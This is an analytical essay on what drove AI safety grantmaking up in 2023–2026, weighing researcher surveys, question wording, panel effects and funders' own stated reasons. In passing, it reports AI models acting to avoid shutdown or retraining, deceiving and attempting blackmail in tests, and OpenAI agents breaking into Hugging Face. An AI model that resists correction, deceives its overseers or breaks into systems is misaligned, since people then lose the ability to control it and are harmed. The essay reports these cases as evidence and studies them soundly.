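Low response rates are a bigger worry, because people who already cared about AI risk may have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in its invitations. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but within each group, those worried about AI risk could still have been more likely to respond.

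### How large a change could the surveys have missed?

Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, against 1,321 in 2023, so the comparison is less precise than the survey totals suggest. The standard deviations were 22.1 and 23 percentage points. For the change in the mean, this gives

change = 16.2 − 15.7 = 0.5 points

standard error = √(22.1² ÷ 149 + 23² ÷ 1,321) = 1.9 points

The 95 per cent interval for the change in the mean runs from a fall of 3.3 percentage points to a rise of 4.3, so the mean could have risen by about a quarter without the surveys detecting it. The hypothetical funder's update from 5 to 9.5 per cent was a rise to 1.9 times the earlier level. A proportional rise that large would have taken the survey mean to about 30 per cent, which the data rule out for the population that answered.

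Answers to another question suggest that researchers became less worried, if anything. AI Impacts asked them to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, while the median stayed at 5 per cent. The share of researchers who gave that outcome at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

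The median answer to the extinction question had doubled by December 2024, but this exaggerates how much opinion had changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 51 out of 100 researchers say 5 per cent and the other 49 say 10 per cent, the median is 5 per cent, but it jumps to 10 per cent if two researchers switch from 5 to 10. Something like this seems to have happened. Across the three versions of the extinction question used in 2024, 51 per cent of researchers answered at least 10 per cent.

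The means changed much less. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2 per cent in 2024 across the three versions pooled, and weighting the 2023 results by the number of answers gives 16.6 per cent. If the 2024 answers were as spread out as those in 2023, this rise of about a tenth is roughly two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of any change.

### What earlier dates would mean for a funder

Funders may have reason to spend faster if they expect powerful AI sooner, even if they think catastrophe is no more likely. Suppose a funder plans to spend $370 million on safety before machines can do every task better than people. The forecast in the 2022 survey was a 50% chance of that within 37 years, so spending evenly over that period would mean $10 million a year. In the 2023 survey, the period was 24 years, which raises annual spending to $15.4 million. In the bookkeeping model, this increase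 counts as urgency.

However, the forecasts predict when AI will reach a capability, not when it will cause harm. An earlier predicted date could also reduce some kinds of funding, such as scholarships for students who won't become experienced researchers for another ten years.

It is also unclear how thoroughly researchers had revised their expectations. For 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. A general impression that AI was advancing faster could have led researchers to move the broad forecast by 13 years without rethinking the details much. But they already expected most of these tasks within a decade or so, which left less room for those dates to move.

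The 2024 survey allows a rough comparison with Coefficient Giving's commitments, which rose 2.1-fold between 2024 and 2025. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the mean extinction estimate rose by a factor of about 1.1, and the time left until an even chance of high-level machine intelligence fell from 24 years to 18, a factor of 1.33. If Coefficient's staff had changed their minds by as much as the researchers, and spending were proportional to both risk and urgency, the combined increase would be

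1.1 × 1.33 = 1.46

Budget, tractability, room for more funding and salience would then have to account for the remaining factor of about 1.4. This calculation is only illustrative, because a single funder's spending can respond more than proportionally to a change in perceived risk, and its staff may not share AI researchers' views.

### Newer forecasts of when AI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. In the April and May 2026 round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member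 of the public by 2037.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are later than the 2042 in AI Impacts' survey, but that doesn't mean experts became more sceptical after 2024. The panel consists of different people, its definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, and its dates exclude the possibility that such AI arrives after 2100 or never.

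Changes in a panel's membership can look like changes of opinion. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals, and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. Suppose half of a panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent and the other half at 4 per cent, for a mean of 17 per cent. If the more worried group grows to 60 per cent of the panel, the mean rises to 19.6 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. That 2.6-point rise is larger than the rise in AI Impacts' pooled mean between 2023 and 2024.

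The safeguard against changes in the sample is to compare only people who answered both times. AI Impacts included such a group in its 2022 survey by inviting back researchers from earlier ones. The makeup of its ordinary samples may change over time. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

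Even within a single survey round, respondents can have different information. On 8 May 2026, near the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark used in some of the questions. Anyone who answered after that date could take the new result into account. A researcher studying the effect of a model release would therefore need the date of each answer as well as the survey date.

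### How much depends on the wording

In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked a different random group of researchers a second version of its extinction question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so this outcome can't be more likely than the one in the general question. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent in both years, twice the median for the general question.

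AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference might be noise or the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge a story's probability by how well it fits their picture of events. Naming a cause can make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap in the larger 2023 survey, where the mean was 19.4 per cent for loss of control and 16.2 per cent for the general question, a difference of 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.2. The change in wording therefore affected the mean more than the year between the surveys did, even though that year included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement.

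Questions about timing are at least as sensitive, as other results from the 2023 survey show.

| What differed between the questions | Even-chance forecasts |
|---|---|
| Respondents gave a probability for set years, or a year for set probabilities | 34 years away or 17 years away |
| The question concerned every task or every occupation | 2047 or 2116 |

Even the longer of the first two forecasts was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022. The expected date for automating every occupation also moved earlier between the two surveys. The wording of the question greatly affects the estimated date, but researchers still became more likely to expect powerful AI soon.

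The general public can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower if they had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily influenced because they are more used to working with numbers.

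Differing definitions of catastrophe cause similar problems. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they judged 18 to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Placing this result after AI Impacts' 5 per cent would make a difference in definitions look like an alarming rise in estimated risk.

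How a survey reports its results matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23 per cent. It first published this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after a critic pointed out the mistake. The two can be very different. If every expert were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", none of them would expect it to be the majority view.

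### Asking people what worries them

A survey question that lists possible answers can make a risk look far more prominent than an open question does. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 46 per cent of researchers said that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. A University College London survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words, and only 3 per cent gave existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

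These results are compatible, because people can take extinction seriously and still worry more about fake videos or lost jobs. A closed question measures what people think about a risk once reminded of it, while an open question is closer to a measure of salience, or which risks come to mind without a prompt. If a public warning raised the 3 per cent figure but left answers to the extinction question unchanged, that would suggest a change in attention rather than in beliefs.

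Policy questions give another measure of opinion. In AI Impacts' surveys, about 35 per cent of researchers in 2023 and 34 per cent in 2024 said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted after the events of summer 2026, or the two questions may measure different opinions, since someone who wants faster progress in medical AI could still want the largest companies to slow down.

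In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how different portrayals of AI affect people's concern about its risks. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Those who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks but remained just as worried about immediate harms. In all groups, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

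Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so the difference in concern must come from what participants read. But it may not be purely a framing effect, because some participants may have learned something from encountering the idea of an AI catastrophe for the first time.

The experiments are also good evidence that a person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about present harms. They don't show whether talk of extinction takes money away from work on present harms, as some argue, because a foundation may have a fixed budget even if its staff can worry more about both.

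The results should not be applied to professional funders, because the participants were members of the public who gave opinions in an online survey and had no budget to divide. Specialists should learn less from a headline, but could be more affected by months of coverage and by what colleagues and donors talk about. The experiments can't show whether these effects exist or how long they last.

### Do AI researchers think like funders?

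AI researchers' views have been a poor guide to AI safety funding over the long run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the 2016 survey, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent. That survey had 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median was still 5 per cent in 2022, but Open Philanthropy's yearly AI safety commitments had grown from $6.6 million to $118.7 million over the same period. Either its staff changed their minds while the typical researcher did not, or most of the growth had other causes.

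Support for more safety research, by contrast, rose almost entirely before ChatGPT and the public warnings. The share of AI researchers who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from just under half in 2016 to 68 per cent in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which used a slightly different question, and has barely changed since. Respondents were judging priority relative to its current level, so if society was already doing more safety research by 2024, the same answer implied a wish for more research in total than it had in 2022.

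Concern about AI risk varies widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used almost the same extinction question as AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Like people who choose to work in AI safety grantmaking, people who attend a talk about existential risk are not a typical group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

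The same evidence may change researchers' and grantmakers' beliefs by different amounts. If the changes were equal, a difference in level between the two groups wouldn't matter. In 2023, a researcher who had never thought about catastrophe could have learned a lot from GPT-4 and the debate that followed, while a specialist grantmaker may have expected such a model for years. Grantmakers could also have updated more than researchers, if safety specialists saw danger signs in the model that other researchers dismissed. Stable opinion among researchers is therefore only weak evidence against a risk update among grantmakers.

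Surveys of other groups may be more relevant to government spending. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed national security leaders. The survey closed before the AI security incidents of 2026, and lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili expected they would have changed the answers. Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether she was right.

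The Forecasting Research Institute could do something similar by questioning the same panellists again. In late spring 2026 it asked them for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The Hugging Face incident happened that July, so the change in their estimates would include its effect, although the panellists still wouldn't be the people deciding on grants.

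### Forecasts by the grantmakers themselves

The most useful missing dataset would record what grantmakers believed before each decision. Everyone who recommends or approves AI safety grants at a foundation would answer a short set of questions every three months, on dates fixed in advance. They would answer again within a week of any major model release or public warning. The questions should separate the causes that grant totals combine:

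- What is the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by 2035, and by 2100?
- By what year is there an even chance of high-level machine intelligence?
- How much good would another $1 million do in your area, compared with a year ago?
- Which risks have you thought about most this week? (This should be an open question.)
- What will AI systems be able to do in a year's time?

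The last question lets researchers check how accurate grantmakers' forecasts are. The website AI Digest ran a survey of this kind for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the forecasts with what happened. A grantmaker who ignores evidence about capabilities is unlikely to be updating carefully on the danger, although an accurate forecast of next year's models wouldn't show that someone is right about extinction.

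Half of the grantmakers should always see the general extinction question and the other half the version about losing control. Each person's answers would then be comparable over time, and researchers could see whether answers to the two versions changed together.

The answers would have to be private. A grantmaker might exaggerate the danger if donors could read her forecasts, or play it down if journalists could read them. An independent research group could hold the data and publish averages after a delay, but the field has so few grantmakers that the group would have to make sure nobody could identify individuals.

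The researchers would link each grant to the last forecast its grantmaker gave before recommending the grant. Later forecasts are less useful, because someone who has just recommended a $20 million grant may raise her estimate of the danger to justify it. The dataset should also include rejected applications and the amounts grantmakers first proposed, since a foundation's total budget may limit what they can award.

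Suppose a grantmaker puts the risk at 10 per cent in both March and June, and her views on timing and tractability stay the same. Between those dates, a widely reported open letter is published, and she starts to mention extinction in her answers to the open question. If she then recommends 40 per cent more money for applications of similar quality, with no change in her budget or in other funders' plans, salience is the most likely explanation. If new evidence had first raised her estimate to 14 per cent, a risk update would be plausible.

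Surveying the same people in each round makes such changes much easier to detect. Suppose a survey follows 40 grantmakers, and the change in an individual's log odds between two rounds has a standard deviation of 0.5. It would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average update equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which would move a 10 per cent estimate to 12.2 per cent. If each round instead surveyed 40 different people, whose log odds had a standard deviation of 1.5, the ratio would have to be about 2.6 for the same chance of detection, enough to move 10 per cent to 22 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the advantage will be large wherever estimates vary more between people than each person's estimate changes between rounds.

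Grantmakers could also take part in an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's. Each would score fictional applications with identical budgets, methods and evidence. Some applications, chosen at random, would describe the problem as a threat of extinction, and the rest would describe it as a fault in a complex engineering system. A consistent difference in scores between the two groups would be direct evidence of a framing effect among professionals, although they might judge more carefully when the money is real.

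## What reasons do funders give for spending more?

Nobody has collected regular forecasts from AI safety grantmakers, so the closest substitute is what they have written about their own decisions. Coefficient Giving has published the most. Between 2023 and 2026, its leaders cited the collapse of another donor, better research opportunities, more staff, earlier dates for powerful AI, evidence of dangerous behaviour in AI models, and an expected wave of new money. They treated public attention mainly as something that changed how much a grant could achieve, and none described it as a reason in itself.

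Funders have reasons to present their decisions favorably, but they made some of these statements before spending the money. Readers can also use them to rule out explanations that seem plausible from the totals alone.

### Two explanations of one review

In the autumn of 2022, Open Philanthropy (as Coefficient was then called) decided to review how it divided money between global health and catastrophic risks. Berger (2023) explained the decision in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* on 10 May 2023, after GPT-4 and the pause letter but 20 days before the extinction statement. One reason he gave was that the organisation's assets had lost almost half their value, which made the trade-off between causes much more direct. The other was that its catastrophic-risk programmes had matured enough to use more money well, after years of being limited mainly by a shortage of good projects. He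 did not mention public concern about AI.

By March 2024 the review was over, and Berger had added four reasons to the list: FTX's collapse, AI's new prominence, the wider range of feasible policies, and his own higher estimate of AI's importance. Open Philanthropy now aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough projects that met its raised threshold.

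The longer list may show that the review included new events as they happened. Or Berger may have been fitting a newly famous subject, in hindsight, into a decision that was already well advanced. Either way, the open letters of 2023 can't have started the review, because they came months later.

Open Philanthropy could also have planned to double its spending without anyone becoming more worried. Berger estimated that the pool of projects above the threshold had been growing by about 50 per cent a year as more people entered the field. At that rate it doubles in

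ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 = 1.7 years

although he saw early signs that the growth was slowing.

This funder's catastrophic-risk grants hardly rose in 2023, which is evidence against an immediate effect from that year's warnings. The warnings could still have had a slower effect by persuading the organisation to hire more people, who then made more grants in 2024 and 2025.

### What staff and donors wrote in 2023

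Some funders' leaders had turned towards AI before any of the open letters. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that he would step back as co-chief executive to work on AI safety, which he had told colleagues on 20 January. His stated reason concerned tractability: he was increasingly excited about particular ways to reduce the risk, such as safety standards. On 23 February, 19 days before GPT-4's release, Dustin Moskovitz replied that he was excited and somewhat relieved, "As AI heats up". He could have meant faster progress, fiercer competition or more public interest. So even a well-timed remark from the donor himself may not show whether he had changed his estimate of the risk or AI had just become more salient.

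The need for more grantmakers also predated the warnings. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session held that October, Luke Muehlhauser said he had delayed expanding his AI governance team because his strategy kept changing and he didn't want to hire people into jobs that might soon disappear. He now thought he should have started by 2021. By 2022 he had far more work than he could do, and when he spoke, his larger team was still constantly turning down opportunities for lack of time.

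The technical research programme had even fewer staff. Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, recalled that all three of the programme's earlier grantmakers left in 2021. She took over technical safety grants in late 2022 and almost immediately had to work full-time on rescue grants for organisations that FTX had funded before its bankruptcy. She was still doing this when ChatGPT was released, and continued until about late January 2023. She estimated that the programme had recommended about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and that it could readily double that or more with enough staff.

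The warnings may still have made the shortage worse, since Cotra linked the pressure on the AI teams to the recent boom in interest and activity. If more people apply and nobody has time to read their proposals, the number of grants stays the same while the backlog grows. A researcher looking only at grants would then miss a large response to the warnings among applicants.

In the October session, a member of the AI governance team, speaking in a personal capacity, said that people at Open Philanthropy were excited about the extinction statement and spent time finding additional signatories before it came out. The funder therefore knew some of the names in advance. An event study would treat the statement as an outside shock, even though some of the funder's staff had helped prepare it. If their grants later increased, the cause could be the same concern that led them to help with the statement.

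### How the reasons changed after 2024

Berger's annual reviews of March 2024 and March 2025 belong to a series that continues with Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to people who could give at least $250,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), also by Berger. In September 2026 Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, explained why its AI commitments were growing so fast.

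| Statement | Model behaviour | Timing of powerful AI | Opportunities | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger, March 2024 | Not given as a reason | Rapid advances raise his expectations | More good projects, wider policy options | Too few, hiring under way | Assets partly recovered, FTX gone |
| Open Philanthropy, March 2025 | Some models act to avoid being switched off or retrained | Seems closer | Technical research improving, policy work harder | New technical team after a failed senior search | Whether to spend much faster is undecided |
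| Open Philanthropy, October 2025 | Deception and attempted blackmail in tests | Many experts expect superhuman systems within a decade | More concrete projects than before | Not given as a reason | More donors needed |
| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | Not given as a reason | Fast progress is now Berger's default expectation | Experiments more tractable | About 70 hires planned | Main donor eager to speed up, new donors likely |
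| Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Not given as a reason | Oehlsen's own timelines have shortened | Existing recipients raise their ambitions | Staff time is still the main limit | Possible wave of new donors |

The two statements from 2025 come closest to describing an update about the danger itself. In March, Berger saw suggestive but inconclusive evidence of problems that researchers had long predicted, such as models trying to preserve themselves. In October, the organisation pointed out that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse. It also cited a survey in which specialists and superforecasters estimated that AI systems as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold. Some models reached that level within months.

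A year later, the emphasis had moved to timing. Oehlsen said her timelines had shortened because of progress in capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. She didn't claim that catastrophe had become more likely. AI researchers' views changed in a similar way between 2022 and 2023. They came to expect powerful AI sooner, but their median estimate of extinction risk didn't rise.

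Oehlsen also did not cite what would seem the obvious evidence, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months before she published her account. She mentioned the incident only because a Redwood Research scientist had helped to investigate it, possibly because the growth in spending had begun earlier. Two of her colleagues had led a project in the spring to speed up grantmaking, and a typical grant now needed only one active approval besides the grant investigator's. The incident may still have influenced the large commitments made in August, but she did not attribute them to it.

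Coefficient seems to have changed its plans during 2026. In his March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because he preferred to build organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. By September, Oehlsen expected commitments to almost triple. Berger may have been cautious in March. But if he meant what he wrote, something that happened between March and September must have caused at least part of the increase. That period includes both the faster procedures and the summer's incidents.

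Faster procedures can release money that a funder already has. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient, says that when a position stays empty, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The next year's grants would then be larger even if the total budget and everyone's beliefs stayed the same.

### A surge outside AI safety

Oehlsen argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so if new donors will bring a great deal of money in two years, a dollar that helps organisations prepare now is worth more than one that arrives with the rest. This argument does not depend on how dangerous AI is.

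Coefficient Giving applied the same reasoning to global health. In December 2025 it promised $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. Coefficient later raised this to $1 billion because it expected much more philanthropic money for such work in future. According to *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell's grants for 2025 totalled $418 million, and GiveWell expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

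The global health commitment shows that the expectation of new donors can move hundreds of millions of dollars without any change in perceived risk, since warnings about AI are very unlikely to have made malaria seem more urgent. This doesn't show that the same expectation explains most of the growth in AI safety funding. Coefficient called the global health increase a one-off, and it could expand these grants without first hiring dozens of its own grantmakers because GiveWell does the research on them.

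### Reasons from other funders

The British government also gave different reasons for the same money at different times. In April 2023, ministers justified the Foundation Model Taskforce's £100 million partly by national capability and public services, whereas the November document introducing the safety institute compared ChatGPT's release with Sputnik. The April announcement is the better guide to why the government spent the money, because ministers wrote it when they committed the funds, although they were also addressing voters and industry. Someone who read only the November document would conclude that alarm about the technology had led the government to spend the £100 million.

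The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives almost no reasons in its published lists, but its assessors' estimates of what each further dollar would achieve may be more useful than an essay, because assessors make them before the funding decision. If the fund released them, a researcher could check whether the same assessor valued an organisation's work more highly in 2026 than in 2025. The researcher would learn little from comparing different assessors, and the fund changes its assessors regularly. Each estimate also combines perceived risk and tractability in a single number, so the assessor would still have to explain why the number rose.

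### What a public explanation can leave out

Funders' own statements can reveal things that grant totals can't, such as a failed search for a senior employee or a donor's hesitation. The admissions are often the most believable parts, because a funder gains little by inventing a disappointing record. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy said it had spent too slowly on technical safety, partly because hiring was difficult and earlier grants had produced disappointing results. It had also been slow to see that better AI models were making such research more useful. However, regret about past caution also helps to justify a larger budget.

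Several accounts of the staff shortage come from job advertisements, which are written to persuade people that one more employee would matter and so tend to stress the shortage. Open Philanthropy's grant and staffing figures support these accounts. Its catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff responsible for them only doubled, so each person was handling about 3.5 times as much money.

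Berger's March 2025 review describes a disappointing year in which interest in AI safety policy fell and organised opposition grew. The appeal to donors seven months later states that AI progress had increased the political appetite for advocacy. Both could be true, because the appeal may cover a longer period, but a donor who read only the appeal would have had a much more optimistic view of the politics.

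The organisation also gave differing accounts of how surprised it was. In a January newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2024) presented two calls for research proposals as a response to "surprisingly rapid progress" in language models. In March, Berger wrote that public interest had surprised the organisation but that the underlying developments had not caught it off guard. He was partly answering critics of its influence, and a long record of preparation was a good answer to them. The two statements are again compatible, since a funder can expect a technology for years and still misjudge its speed. But someone coding these documents for evidence of a risk update would find it in the newsletter and not in Berger's account.

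Honest people may also not know what influenced them. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A grantmaker who reads about AI every day could be just as unaware of how the coverage affects her judgement.

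Influence from colleagues is especially hard to separate from learning. In his 2026 letter, Berger admitted that he had started each of the past few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted events better than he had. Moving towards the views of better forecasters is a sensible response to evidence. But a group can also drift towards the views of its most confident members without anyone checking their record, and a letter written after that would read much the same. Berger also noted that extrapolating from recent growth, as he was doing, can drive financial bubbles.

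### Tracing one decision

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events. They work out what each possible cause implies about the steps leading to a decision, then look for those steps in dated records. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, and it fails if the supposed cause came after the decision. Finding a smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but not finding one proves little. An example would be a memo asking for a larger budget because the extinction statement had changed a director's mind.

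Coefficient's giving to technical AI safety research is a suitable case. According to Berger, it rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The table shows what five explanations predict.

| Explanation | Internal memos | Order of events | Rejected applications | Projects that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Mention news and public debate, but no new estimate of risk | Attention rises first | Similar proposals fail before the rise and succeed after it | Those closest to the news |
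| Risk update | Record a higher probability of harm or an earlier date | Estimates change before budgets | Earlier ones fail because the danger seems remote | Work on the danger in question |
| Tractability | Expect better results per dollar | New models or methods come first | Earlier ones fail because the research looks unpromising | Research that has become possible |
| Staff capacity | Describe backlogs | Hiring or faster approval comes first | Good ones wait or get no review | Areas with new staff |
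| Budget | Record a larger allocation | The donor's decision comes first | Good ones fail for lack of money | Most programmes |

The order of events counts against salience as the explanation. The best-known warnings came in 2023, and by Berger's account political interest had fallen by 2024, yet the jump in spending came in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that a foundation driven by public attention would have waited this long one time in five, and one driven by staff and research opportunities four times in five. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so someone who began with even odds should put the second explanation at 80 per cent. The true ratio could be lower, because attention within the AI safety field may not have followed political attention.

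A larger budget explains only a small part of the rise. Coefficient's total giving grew by a little over half in 2025. If its technical safety funding had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $70 million. In March of that year, Coefficient was still considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, and finding good projects was a major part of that question.

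The staff capacity explanation passes its hoop test. Peter Favaloro took over the programme in late 2024 and built a new team, which issued a large call for proposals early in 2025 with a quicker approval process. The year's $157 million went to more than 200 grants, an average of less than $785,000, and staff had to assess each one. Cotra had predicted in October 2023 that more staff would allow the programme to double or more. Her prediction is useful evidence because she made it before the increase. However, doubling the 2023 level would have produced perhaps $60 million, far less than the 2025 total.

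Tractability can explain some of the rest. Early in 2025, with most of the year's grants still to come, Berger wrote that technical research was becoming more fruitful and that the call would distribute at least $40 million within months. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such work before Open Philanthropy expanded, which suggests that worthwhile projects existed and that Open Philanthropy's ability to recognise and assess them was part of what changed. Berger wrote both the review and the letter a year later, so they are not independent confirmations.

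A risk update is the hardest explanation to separate from tractability, because the same experiments support both. When a model in a test acts to avoid retraining, funders have more reason to think the danger is real, and researchers can study a behavior that was previously hypothetical. Similar projects would gain funding under either explanation.

The public record therefore suggests that staff capacity and tractability, rather than salience, were the main causes of the growth in 2025. It doesn't settle how much a risk update contributed. The internal memo that set the size of the call for proposals might show whether its writers had raised their estimate of the danger or only their estimate of what research could achieve. Internal files on the applications rejected in 2023 and 2024 would show whether grantmakers had read similar proposals and found them unpromising, or had never had time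 to read them.
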